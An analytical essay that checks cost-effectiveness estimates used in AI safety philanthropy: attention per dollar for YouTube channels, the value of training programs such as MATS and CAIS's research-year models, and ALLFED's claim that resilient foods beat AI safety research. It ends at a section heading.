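YouTube counts every view, so people who make videos about AI risk have better data than people who campaign for a treaty or a seat in Congress. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen used that data to rank ten channels by attention per dollar in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers? Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). Chen works for Manifund, and Abramovitch recommends grants there. Donors to global health can compare programs by the cost of a year of healthy life, and Abramovitch and Chen wanted a similar unit for AI safety. They started with YouTube because its numbers were the easiest to collect.

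### How the authors scored a channel

The formula is:

score = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) / dollars

The first three inputs give the total minutes watched. Abramovitch wrote a program to collect view counts and video lengths, and assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average, a figure he got from talking to creators. When creators sent him their own data, he used that instead. For costs, he added up spending and a market salary for anyone working unpaid, then subtracted income from advertisements and sponsors.

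The other three inputs are quality weights:

- **Audience** is 1 for a random human being and higher for viewers with more influence. Abramovitch suggests that an audience consisting only of the US president might deserve a billion.
- **Fidelity** compares a minute of the channel with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years.
- **Alignment** runs from -1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants viewers to hear.

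Abramovitch's program estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos. Abramovitch guessed that the work had cost $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles's audience weight was 12 and his other weights were all 1, so his score was 31.6 × 12, or 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, received an audience weight of only 4. If Miles had received the same weight, his score would have fallen to 126.

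Miles then supplied corrections. YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes on his own channel. He estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. According to an AI research tool he used, his grants came to only about $300,000.

| Inputs | Miles's score |
|---|---|
| As in the study | 379 |
| Audience weight of 4 | 126 |
| Audience weight of 1 | 32 |
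| YouTube's record of his watch time | 557 |
| The same, plus Computerphile | 1,724 |
| The same, counting only $300,000 of costs | 5,747 |

The last row is too generous because other people produce Computerphile and the calculation leaves out what they spend. Chen also explained that the $1 million was supposed to include income Miles gave up while funding himself. Even without that row, reasonable people could give the best-known channel in the field scores that differ by a factor of 50.

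### Where the weights came from

The 12 came out of a disagreement over whether to rank Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster with a very influential audience. Chen wanted to include him, but Abramovitch thought that few of his episodes were about AI safety. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. He met around 46 of them at a social event called Taco Tuesday or at Mox, a San Francisco venue run by Manifund, and the other four were acquaintances who worked in AI safety. He reported that everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of Miles's videos.

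Michaël Trazzi, who makes a podcast called The Inside View and posts clips on TikTok, objected that the poll doesn't show what Abramovitch took from it, just as most *Star Trek* viewers aren't physicists even if most physicists have seen it. The poll suggests that people on the edges of AI safety in San Francisco know about Miles, who was making AI safety videos first, but it is weak evidence about his average viewer. Abramovitch's better argument was that many of Miles's viewers found him through Computerphile and are young and technically minded, the kind of people trading firms pay a lot to reach.

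Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, suggested using advertising prices to set the audience weight. He said advertisers pay roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long video and 10 to 100 times less for a short one. Reviewers who used these prices would at least get the same weight, but an advertising price is still a proxy for the influence a donor cares about.

Abramovitch based the fidelity weights on his own viewing, giving Miles a 1 and nobody else more than 0.5. The authors acknowledged that the alignment weights reflect personal values, and they invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own weights.

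Trazzi did so, first proposing a combined weight of 2.0 for his TikTok clips, which the authors had weighted at about 0.1. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anything on TikTok deserved the 0.9 Trazzi had given for fidelity. Trazzi agreed and halved the fidelity score, which lowered the combined weight to 1.0.

He had also found an error in the data. The study listed his clips at 18 minutes per dollar before weighting, but his records gave 160, even using Abramovitch's figure for costs. Correcting the minutes raises his score about ninefold, and his new weights raise it another tenfold, taking it from about 1.8 to 160. Anyone with access to his TikTok account can check the corrected minutes, but the new weights replace someone else's opinion of his work with his own.

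Trazzi had asked the authors to delay publication. Chen replied that they had very little staff time and preferred to publish early and correct mistakes in public. This worked fairly well, since creators found several large errors within days, but the first version to circulate was the least accurate.

### Minutes or views

Michael Dickens, who later rebuilt the model of the Bores election, re-ranked the channels by views per dollar, using the authors' data without the quality weights. He also published an index that averages views and minutes, which lets a reader work backward to approximate minutes per dollar:

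| Channel | Views per dollar | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 18 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 350 |
| AI Species | 35 | 340 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 170 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 230 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 140 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 55 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 27 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 18 |

Trazzi's clips rank first by views but tie for last by minutes. Much of that gap comes from the data error, since at 160 minutes per dollar they would rank fifth. The Future of Life Institute's position is also doubtful. Trazzi pointed out that its 17 million views were for the institute's whole channel, including about 12 million for three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war, while the $500,000 cost looked like a guess for the podcast alone. The podcast had about 1 million views, or two per dollar,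 which would put it ninth. AI in Context and AI Species are in the top three on both measures, so a donor can have more confidence in their rankings.

Abramovitch and Chen reported that AI Species and Cognitive Revolution ranked highest after weighting, and that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. But by their inputs, Miles scores 379 and Cognitive Revolution, with a combined weight of about 2.4, scores around 550, both above that range. The range looks closer to the unweighted figures.

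The difference matters because they then compared the channels with other ways of buying attention. They estimate that promoting a video on YouTube and running a Super Bowl advertisement each get about 8 unweighted minutes per dollar. They tripled the Super Bowl figure to 24 because the game's viewers are mostly American. Abramovitch said elsewhere that income would justify a weight of 7 for the average American, which would raise that figure to more than 50.

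Dickens preferred to count views because he thought the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. Another reader, Jeff Kaufman, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. He also pointed out that the study couldn't show short videos to be poor value, because choosing to count minutes already assumes that they are.

Abramovitch wasn't sure about Kaufman's choice, but he would take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over the 100 million. This implies that he considers a minute of the long video worth at least about 60% of a minute of the short one. He asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video under a minute long. One reader answered that hardly anyone acts because of a single video, and that a short clip is useful because the platform then shows the viewer more of the same. Nobody in the exchange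 had data on what viewers did.

### What counts as a cost

Trazzi put the cost of his clips at $8,000, the amount of grant money he had used. The study put it at $24,000, which Abramovitch later said should be $26,000, or 13 weeks at the $2,000 a week Trazzi had requested. Abramovitch argued that counting only the money used would let creators improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. He is right, because creators can't work unpaid forever and could spend that time on something else.

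Abramovitch's decision to subtract income from cost is harder to defend. Cognitive Revolution cost an estimated $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so he counted its cost as $250,000, which tripled its score. If it had earned another $250,000, its cost would have been zero and its score infinite. He admitted that the channel "somewhat breaks my formulas". A podcast that pays for itself may be excellent, but its income is a reason to doubt that it needs a donation. He also acknowledged that he had measured average cost-effectiveness, whereas a donor needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve.

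The cost data also varied in quality. Abramovitch first estimated Rational Animations' funding at about $3.5 million by adding up published grants, but the channel then told him it was $4.4 million. He used a cost of $126,000 for AI in Context's first video, which the team later put at about $160,000.

The host of Doom Debates also complained that the ranking penalizes young channels that have paid their startup costs but haven't yet found an audience. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would claim to be about to grow. Leaving it out makes sense when scoring past results, but a funder deciding whom to support next year can't ignore growth.

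### From minutes to changed minds

In his reply to Kaufman, Abramovitch said he was ultimately trying to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to the government. Trazzi (2025) argued in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that if action is the goal, Siliconversations, a channel missing from the ranking, should be at the top. One of its videos urged viewers to email their representatives and produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A video Rational Animations made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi had heard from people involved that it led to far fewer emails.

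Trazzi therefore proposed replacing minutes with the number of views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. This is an improvement, because the emails are actual actions that somebody counted. But an email is also a proxy, and a video that only asks for emails will score higher than one that explains a difficult idea. He recognized that the formula could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. He then added weights for originality and for how neglected a type of video is, but evaluators could disagree about both weights.

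Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos, thought a more accurate title for the study would have asked about the cost per view. YouTube's statistics don't show whether anyone understood a video or believed it. In his own workshops, Percy asks people before and after how important the AI revolution is. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to about 40%. This is direct evidence of changed opinions, but he collects it as soon as the workshop ends, when people may give the answer they think he wants.

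The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mostly through newspapers, had been surveying its audiences for some time. Its founder reported that an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that the change persisted. He put the total at 1.8 million people and the attention gained at 254 minutes per dollar.

These figures imply that changing a mind costs 2 to 4 cents, assuming readers spend one to two minutes on an article. That seems too cheap. The founder based his audience estimate mostly on newspaper circulation, and conceded that it might be too high, since many people who buy a paper don't read every article. If only a tenth of buyers read the relevant article, the cost would be 20 to 40 cents, which is still very low. The survey result is more valuable than the total, because other groups could use the same method to test their videos.

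One reader compared the study's unit to the number of bed nets a malaria charity distributes. Donors who want to prevent malaria can accept a count of nets because trials have shown how many cases a net prevents. Nobody has done the equivalent for a minute of video, so a funder who pays for minutes will get more minutes, but they may come from longer videos or from fans who already agree. Dickens's suggestion to discount views from existing subscribers, which YouTube reports to creators, would help with the second problem.

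Later work hasn't filled this gap. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025), Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours, which runs the channel, wrote that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed their behavior. The team's estimates of the value of an hour of watching ranged from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organization's website. At $0.11 per hour watched, the first video cost between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. A better argument for the video than any precise score is that Messinger considered even $33 acceptable compared with the organization's other programs.

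### How 120 minutes per dollar became a reason to fund a fellowship

When Chen introduced the study on Manifund's site, he mentioned that Manifund might run a fellowship for video creators at Mox. An undated proposal from Mox describes such a program, with 20 fellows making videos full time for three months. It opens by claiming, without a source or calculation, that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes, which it calls "remarkable efficiency".

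The number probably comes from the study. The ten channels in the table average about 140 minutes per dollar, with a median just under 100, but neither figure is weighted by how much each channel spent. Abramovitch said that Rational Animations had spent more than all the other channels combined, so most of the money bought about 27 minutes per dollar. Miles, whom Mox names as one of its models, got 32 minutes per dollar.

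The figure of 120 supports the modest conclusion that some established channels have attracted attention far more cheaply than advertisers can. A donor can't use it to predict what 20 newcomers will achieve, because the study covered channels that people in the field had heard of and left out creators who tried and gave up. Luck also matters a lot. The AI in Context team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for its first video and got 8.9 million. Its second got 2.7 million, and the cost of an hour watched rose from $0.11 to $0.39. In the study's units, minutes per dollar fell from about 550 to about 150. The second video was still a success, but a donor who expected it to match the first would have overestimated the minutes watched per dollar by a factor of 3.5.

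Chen and Akshyae Singh founded a similar program, the Frame Fellowship, which Singh ran with Mox from January to March 2026. In the fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026), Singh reported that 11 fellows had made more than 260 pieces of content and received an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks. Converting these views into minutes requires knowing how long people watched. Trazzi's TikTok clips held viewers for about 0.8 minutes and AI in Context's first video for about 9.4. At 0.8 minutes per view, the fellowship reached 120 minutes per dollar only if it cost less than about $47,000. At 9.4 minutes, it could have cost up to about $550,000. A donor who knows the budget and the mix of videos could work out which watch time is closer, though the fellowship should also get some credit for the fellows' later videos.

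In a separate request from late 2025, *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, Singh (2025) asked for up to $55,000 to pay 100 small creators and used views instead of minutes. Singh forecast 11 to 14 million views at $3.90 to $5 per thousand, or 200 to 256 views per dollar. That is about the same as Trazzi's clips and far above every other channel in the table. The division is correct, but one of the rates behind it is wrong. Singh planned to pay $100 for a video with 5,000 to 50,000 views and described this as $2 to $4 per thousand, although the rate at 5,000 views is $20 per thousand.

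Singh's first lesson from the fellowship was to "Optimize for inputs, not outcomes" by making more videos and experimenting faster. This may be good advice for a new creator, who can control how many videos to make but not how many people watch. For a funder, though, the number of videos is an even less direct measure of viewers' beliefs than minutes watched. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the fellows* announced a second group of 14 creators in August 2026. Donors could make further funding conditional on a survey in which some people watch the fellows' videos and others watch something unrelated. A month later, both groups would report what they think about AI risk and whether they have done anything about it.

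## Training programs: the value of one more safety researcher

People who run training programs know their participants by name and can ask years later where they work, whereas people who make videos rarely learn what their viewers did next. Turning those careers into an impact estimate requires putting a value on each researcher. Three public attempts to do this use different units. The 2023 microdooms model uses the existential risk that one more career removes, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 models use the amount of research, and a 2026 calculator uses charitable donations.

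### Dividing the risk among researchers

The microdooms model's 49 microprobabilities per career depend on how quickly returns diminish. The model assumes that the reduction in risk grows with the logarithm of the workforce, reaching 20 percentage points at 100,000 people. This formula reproduces the published figure almost exactly:

reduction = 20 points × ln(people) / ln(100,000)

With 350 people in the field, the model's figure for 2023, the 351st adds just under 50 microprobabilities.

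The formula also implies that those 350 people had already removed about 10 points, half of what 100,000 could achieve. It credits the second person in the field with removing 1.2 points, or 12,000 microprobabilities. That is over 200 times as much as the 351st, which is hard to believe. The curve might still be reasonable near 350 people, but nobody has data to fit it to.

A second version assumes outright that the 350 people had removed 10 points, an average of 286 microprobabilities each, and that a tenth of them did 90% of the good. The top 35 would then have removed about 2,600 each, and the median person 31. If this is right, a training program is valuable mostly because it might find one of these top contributors, and the average is a poor guide to what a typical graduate will achieve. A third version spreads 10 points evenly over the recruits needed to reach 10,000 people, which gives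 10 microprobabilities each.

The microdooms essay concluded from all this that one more professional removes at least one microprobability. That depends on the total reduction, which is a guess in all three versions:

| Version | Published estimate | If the total reduction is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, next recruit | 49 | 4.9 |
| Unequal impact, median person | 31 | 3.1 |
| Straight line, next recruit | 10 | 1 |

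The claimed minimum barely holds if the total risk reduction is cut tenfold, and fails if the cut is any larger. A tenfold increase is impossible in the logarithmic version, because nobody can remove 200 percentage points of risk. The essay warns that its models assume a risk from AI above 20%, so a donor who puts the risk at 5% has to lower the total before using them. The ideal size of the workforce matters much less, since raising it from 100,000 to a million only lowers the estimate from 49 to 41.

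The estimate depends heavily on the field's current size, which has grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research, compared with 400 in total in 2022. With 1,100 people, the same formula gives 16 microprobabilities for the next recruit, so quoting the earlier figure of 49 overstates the model's result by a factor of three.

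The essay also converts its result into money. One microprobability corresponds to 8,000 of the people now alive, which is worth $40 million at $5,000 per life saved. A career, at 49 microprobabilities, would be worth almost $2 billion. These figures estimate what the risk reduction is worth, not what it would cost to buy, a distinction NunoSempere illustrated with headphones. At NunoSempere's minimum of $5.4 million per basis point, a donor could buy the same reduction for $2.6 million.

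One defender of the unit argued that someone who expects 10^20 future people and someone who expects 10^40 can't agree on what a project is worth, but can agree on how many microprobabilities it removes. Another reader pointed out that they may disagree about that too. If one expects the dangerous period to last a century and the other expects it to last a year, the second will think the same cut in this year's risk removes about 100 times as much total risk.

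### Counting research in quality-adjusted years

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) stops one link earlier in the chain, at research. So does its companion, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year. This is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning who is at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. The models convert other work into this unit by multiplying seven factors:

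- **Research labor** is the share of a full working year that the person spends on research.
- **Scientist-equivalence** is 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student.
- **Ability** is 1 for the average machine learning researcher.
- **Relevance** is 1 for adversarial robustness, 10 for work on trojans (harmful behavior that someone has hidden in a model) and 0 for topics that the Center considers to have little bearing on safety.
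- **Productivity** is measured against the person's own peak. PhD students are at about half of theirs midway through the degree.
- **Time discount** makes each year of delay cost 20% of the value.
- **Retention** is the chance that the person still works in AI.

The models add up the product over 60 years, once with the program and once without it. They define the program's benefit as the difference, so it is already a counterfactual effect.

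| Program | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: one scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
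| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

A party ranks first, by a factor of nearly nine. It cost about $15 per guest, which implies roughly 350 guests, and the organizers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. Each guest is therefore credited with over 0.4 research years, or about five months of a scientist's work. No single input looks outrageous. The model assumes that guests shift their research only very slightly toward safety, but that the shift lasts for years, and it gives professors, who made up many of the guests, ten times the weight.

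The estimate depends on that small shift. For the prize, the modelers assumed that scientists and academics already spent half their time on relevant trojan research and that 2% of their work moved toward it afterward, raising average relevance from 5.05 to 5.15. They got such figures by asking practitioners for their beliefs and adjusting the answers for consistency. In a footnote, they call this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommend comparing participants' research before and after the program with that of a control group.

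If the social shifted research by a tenth as much, it would still produce 2,900 research years per $1 million, more than anything else except the workshop. But five minutes at a party could plausibly have no effect on most guests, and the model contains no evidence either way. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that two plausible views of relevance could change a result more than a thousandfold. It also declined to replace workshops with parties, as its ranking would suggest, because a social can't use much money.

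The time discount is nearly as influential. Undergraduate stipends score 18,000 per $1 million before the adjustments for productivity, retention and delay, and 340 after them. At a discount rate of 20% a year, research done eight years from now is worth a sixth of research done today. The argument for this rate is that a new subfield grows exponentially, so early researchers shape the work that follows. Others think the best safety work can't be done until more advanced systems exist, in which case the discount should be small or even negative. The student group ranks first among the student programs at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

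The modelers described most of their inputs as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought" and said the models should support decisions rather than determine them. The Atlas Fellowship's organizers were too busy to discuss the inputs for their program, so the modelers leaned toward optimism when unsure. Atlas still came last. The modelers' unit gives no value to lobbyists or politicians, so it can't compare a workshop with ControlAI or the Bores campaign.

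### A reader looks for the missing 10x

The two baselines matter because they represent the alternative of paying someone to do research. One reader of the student models was confused that funding one scientist for a year could produce 84 years of research. Another worked out most of the explanation. The scientist moves from a topic with a relevance of 0 to one with a relevance of 10 and has 10 times the average ability, and multiplying the two gives 100. Someone replied that discounting and productivity lower this to 84.

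The same reply included a rough derivation of the PhD student's figure: 100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (scientist-equivalence) × 5 (years) × about 0.5 (delay) = 12.5. More exact inputs bring this down to the published 8.7. Then oliver z, who also posted the Center's job openings, confirmed that the 100 was 10x for relevance times 10x for ability.

The modelers had published their code, and a reader who checked the parameter files found every ability variable set to one. The reader then printed the average ability for all the models, which also appeared to be one, and asked where the 10x was coming from. The thread ends with that question unanswered.

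The professional models deliberately set every participant's ability to 1, because anyone can attend a social or enter a prize contest. That explains part of the discrepancy, but not the baselines, which are supposed to use 10, or the student programs, which are supposed to use values from 0.9 to 1.5.

The published results do include the missing factor of 10. Without it, one year of work with a relevance of 10 and an ability of 1 can't be worth more than 10 research years, but the table lists 84. The factor may have entered through a different variable or a later step, or the table may have been produced from files other than the public ones. Somebody who knows the code could probably settle this in a few minutes. Until then, an outsider can't be sure that the repository produces the published numbers.

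A donor would also want to know how much the 10x matters. Changing only the scientist's ability gives:

| Ability of the funded scientist | Research years per $1 million | Programs that do better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | All except Atlas |
| 10 | 170 | Stipends, prize, workshop, social |
| 100 | 1,700 | Workshop, social |

Training programs would look better than the Center claimed if the 10x figure were a mistake. But if the funder could reliably find someone 100 times as productive as average, a direct grant would be better than any of the four student programs.

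Code cannot show which row is right. The modelers thought that researchers with publication records might differ in ability by several orders of magnitude, but that nobody could be so confident about students ahead of time. That is a good reason to give an established scientist a 10 and an undergraduate a 1. It is a weaker reason to give the PhD student a 10, because a funder choosing a new PhD student has little record to go on. A reviewer could get some evidence by comparing the later output of people funders selected with that of their peers.

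The episode is still an argument for publishing the models. The modelers wanted explicit models partly so that people who disagreed could identify which input they disputed, and they invited critics to propose their own models. An applicant who had written only that funding good scientists is "competitive" with running student groups would have made the same assumption about ability, but nobody could have found it. Another reader asked for a label on each important input showing whether it came from the Center for AI Safety's own views or from evidence such as participant surveys. *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models* was meant to define every input and give its value, but the reader wanted to know where the values came from.

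### A career in donations per year

The author of the 2026 calculator, a college freshman choosing a career, wanted to know how much a person would have to give to GiveWell's charities to do as much good as an AI safety researcher. The calculation has six main inputs:

1. AI has a 0.75% chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. The career starts in May 2029 and ends after 3.6 years, when AI overtakes human researchers. Beginners produce less than average, so this amounts to 1.7 researcher-years in a field with 15,000.
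3. Each doubling of the field's total research cuts the risk by 5%.
4. The researcher gets 30% of the credit, because somebody else might have done the job.
5. About 90 billion people are at stake. They are the 8 billion now alive and half of an expected 165 billion future people, since civilization might recover.
6. A donor can save a life for $4,000.

In the published result, the whole career is equivalent to a donation of $13.6 million. Advanced AI might soon end poverty, or kill the people whom donors save, and either would make a donation worth less. A further adjustment for these possibilities raises the equivalent donation to $18.4 million, or $5.1 million a year.

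Multiplying the six inputs for one additional researcher gives only about $6.7 million. The published total is closer to each researcher's equal share of three doublings' worth of progress, which is an average effect, not a marginal one. If this is an error, correcting it would give about $2.5 million a year, which is still "a few million" and doesn't change the conclusion.

The author had attributed the first input, 0.75%, to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. A member of the group wrote in to say that its published estimate was 25%, and that 0.75% was lower than any individual member's forecast. The January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of when AI would reach human level didn't exist either. The author had used Claude to find sources, hadn't double-checked the number and could no longer say where it came from. In May 2026 the author added a correction and warned that other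 numbers were probably wrong too, so the author now endorses the post only as an illustration.

Tracing the number to its source would have caught this in minutes. The result scales almost directly with the chance of catastrophe:

| Whose estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Equivalent donation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 0.38% | $2.6 million |
| The calculator's default | 0.75% | $5.1 million |
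| Domain experts in the same tournament | 3% | $20 million |
| Median of 2,778 AI researchers | 5% | $34 million |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | $170 million |

These groups were not all forecasting exactly the same event, but the error clearly made the result too low by Samotsvety's standards. An underestimate suits an author who wanted a lower bound, but the error would have been much worse in a funding request that used the high figure.

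Replaceability, the fourth input, is harder to look up. The author described the 30% as a judgment call and doubted that anyone could measure it. The career is worth about $510,000 a year at 3% and $17 million at 100%. The author's evidence was that applications to MATS grow by 80% a year while the number of working researchers grows by only 25%. But if applicants are multiplying faster than jobs, somebody who turns down a place seems easier to replace, not harder.

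Several readers were more worried that safety research might increase risk. One thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. The author suggested a 90% chance that each doubling cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it adds 10%. This lowers the expected benefit by only a fifth, but at even odds the expected benefit is zero. The reader replied that adjusting the inputs mattered less than having a theory of why earlier work had backfired and how to avoid repeating it. A funder could reasonably ask a training program for such a theory.

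### What alumni went on to do

MATS has the best-documented alumni in the field. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 fellows have passed through the program in four years, about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded startups in the field. Earlier results were similar. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that five months after one 2024 cohort finished, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. These figures are better evidence than anything in the 2023 models about whether trainees stay in the field, but not about what they would have done without the program.

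The more recent survey data should be read cautiously. A MATS (2026) analysis draws on 123 alumni who chose to respond and treats its results as an upper bound, because successful people are more likely to answer. Its table shows 83% to 100% of each cohort working at AI safety organizations, but its written summary gives a range starting at 50%. In the latest cohort, 94% reportedly work at a safety organization and 100% at a frontier lab. Few people hold both jobs, so either the categories overlap or the answers were coded wrongly.

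Respondents also said how MATS had helped them, most often citing greater research skill (32 mentions), a stronger résumé (30) and professional connections (24). These benefits can differ in their counterfactual effect, because new skill adds to what the field can do, while a stronger résumé may just help a fellow get a job that another good candidate would otherwise have taken.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports that 78% of alumni who had published said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, said the organization wouldn't exist without MATS. If impact is as unequal as the second microdooms model assumes, one such organization could have more impact than all the ordinary careers in its cohort combined. But Hobbhahn's account is a subjective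 judgment about a counterfactual that nobody observed.

MATS could better estimate its effect with data it already has by comparing the later careers of applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff for its final stage. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places, and the 600 or so with the highest scores reached that stage. Only one finalist in five got a place, so the difference between the groups would be only about a fifth of the effect of attending, and MATS might have to pool several cohorts to detect it.

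In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compiled profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs and found that 21.5% had also attended another fellowship, so two programs may count the same researcher as a success. Clay also estimated that 4.5% worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams. A donor who thinks such work increases risk should give those careers a negative value, not the zero that the Center for AI Safety's examples give irrelevant research.

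*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, argues for funding this work because one person who recruits several others multiplies their own effect. It also cites the funder's surveys and conversations, which suggest that past programs had large, predictable effects on people now in the field. This evidence is relevant, but it covers only people for whom the programs worked, and some of them would have entered the field anyway.

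Arb Research tried to separate the two groups for AI Safety Camp, where participants work on research projects in teams. It estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became safety researchers who otherwise would not have, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. If nobody who ignored the survey became a researcher because of the camp, the rate would be only 1.6%, and each new researcher would cost about five times as much. Both rates are far below the 80% that MATS reports, but the programs differ and the figures measure different things. A donor needs to know what Arb estimated, which is the share of participants who became researchers because of the program.

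A reader converted Arb's figures into research years. At $30,000 each, $1 million produces 33 researchers, or 333 years of research if each works for ten years. A 20% annual discount reduces this to 150, and only half of the researchers become scientists, which leaves 75. A three-year delay before they start would halve that again. The result falls between those for MLSS and the student group in the Center's table, and it is based on people whose outcomes were tracked.

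The same figures make the cost of reducing risk look implausibly low. If a program spends $30,000 per new researcher and each removes 49 microprobabilities of risk, a basis point of risk reduction costs about $61,000, nearly 90 times less than NunoSempere's minimum. But the program's cost per researcher excludes the researcher's later salary, a larger expense that other donors must pay. Ten years at $150,000 a year would add $1.5 million, raising the cost per basis point to about $3 million, or over $9 million with the 2025 workforce.

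## Resilient foods: a claim to beat AI safety, reviewed by outsiders

Charities that work on other dangers have to persuade AI safety donors that their cause is at least as good. ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies how to feed people if smoke from a nuclear war blocks the sun for years. Its co-founder, David Denkenberger, has argued since 2018 that this work is better value than AI safety research. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) estimated a 98% to 99% chance that the next dollar would do more for humanity's long-term future if it went to resilient foods rather than AI safety. For the hundred-millionth dollar, they estimated an 84% to 93% chance.

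Resilient foods are foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The world stores about half a year's worth of food, and by one estimate about 90% of the people who survived a nuclear war would starve if the sun then stayed blocked for five years. Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive, so the proposal is to spend up to about $100 million on research and planning in advance.

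### How the model compares food with AI

The benefit of preparing for a catastrophe is:

benefit per dollar = (yearly chance × years of protection × share of the future lost × share of that loss prevented) / cost

The model calculates this for a full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia and for a sudden 10% drop in world food production, then adds the results. It subtracts a few percent at most for moral hazard, in case governments keep larger arsenals because they expect people to be fed. It has two sets of inputs. One combines Denkenberger's figures with a survey of researchers, and the other comes from a co-author, Anders Sandberg.

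| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Years of protection | 20 | 75 |
| Share of the future lost in a nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of the future lost in a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the loss prevented, nuclear war | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the loss prevented, shortfall | 30% | 30% |
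| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the survey version's averages gives a gain of about 1.5 percentage points from nuclear war and 2.3 from shortfalls. Sandberg's averages give 0.5 points from nuclear war and less than 0.01 from shortfalls. Resilient foods are better value than AI safety in both versions, but shortfalls account for more than half of the benefit in the survey version and almost none in Sandberg's.

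The paper's AI safety model is adapted from one by the Oxford Prioritisation Project. On average, it assumes that AI carries about a 5% existential risk, that 500 researchers will be working on the problem when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. A researcher costs $6 million over a career and adds 2.3 people to the eventual field. These averages work out to about 10 microprobabilities per career, a fifth of the 49 in the microdooms essay. For a donor who puts the risk from AI at 25%, the estimated benefit of AI safety work would be about five times as large.

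The authors then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 32,000 draws. The stated confidence is the share of draws in which food did better:

| Dollar given to resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next one | 400x, 98% | 100x, 99% |
| The average one | 20x, 92% | 10x, 97% |
| The hundred-millionth | 6x, 84% | 4x, 93% |

The 400x multiplier depends on how little had already been spent on the field. The paper assumes logarithmic returns and puts earlier funding at under $1 million. The next dollar is then worth about 20 times the average one, which matches the table, although the text gives five times. If earlier spending had been $4 million, the multiplier would be closer to 100x. That correction is realistic, since Open Philanthropy has given about $3 million to a team at Penn State University for similar research.

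None of the percentages, including the 98%, allow for the model being wrong. The authors acknowledge this, which is the paper's most important caveat, and say that such doubts greatly reduce their overall confidence.

### Eight survey answers

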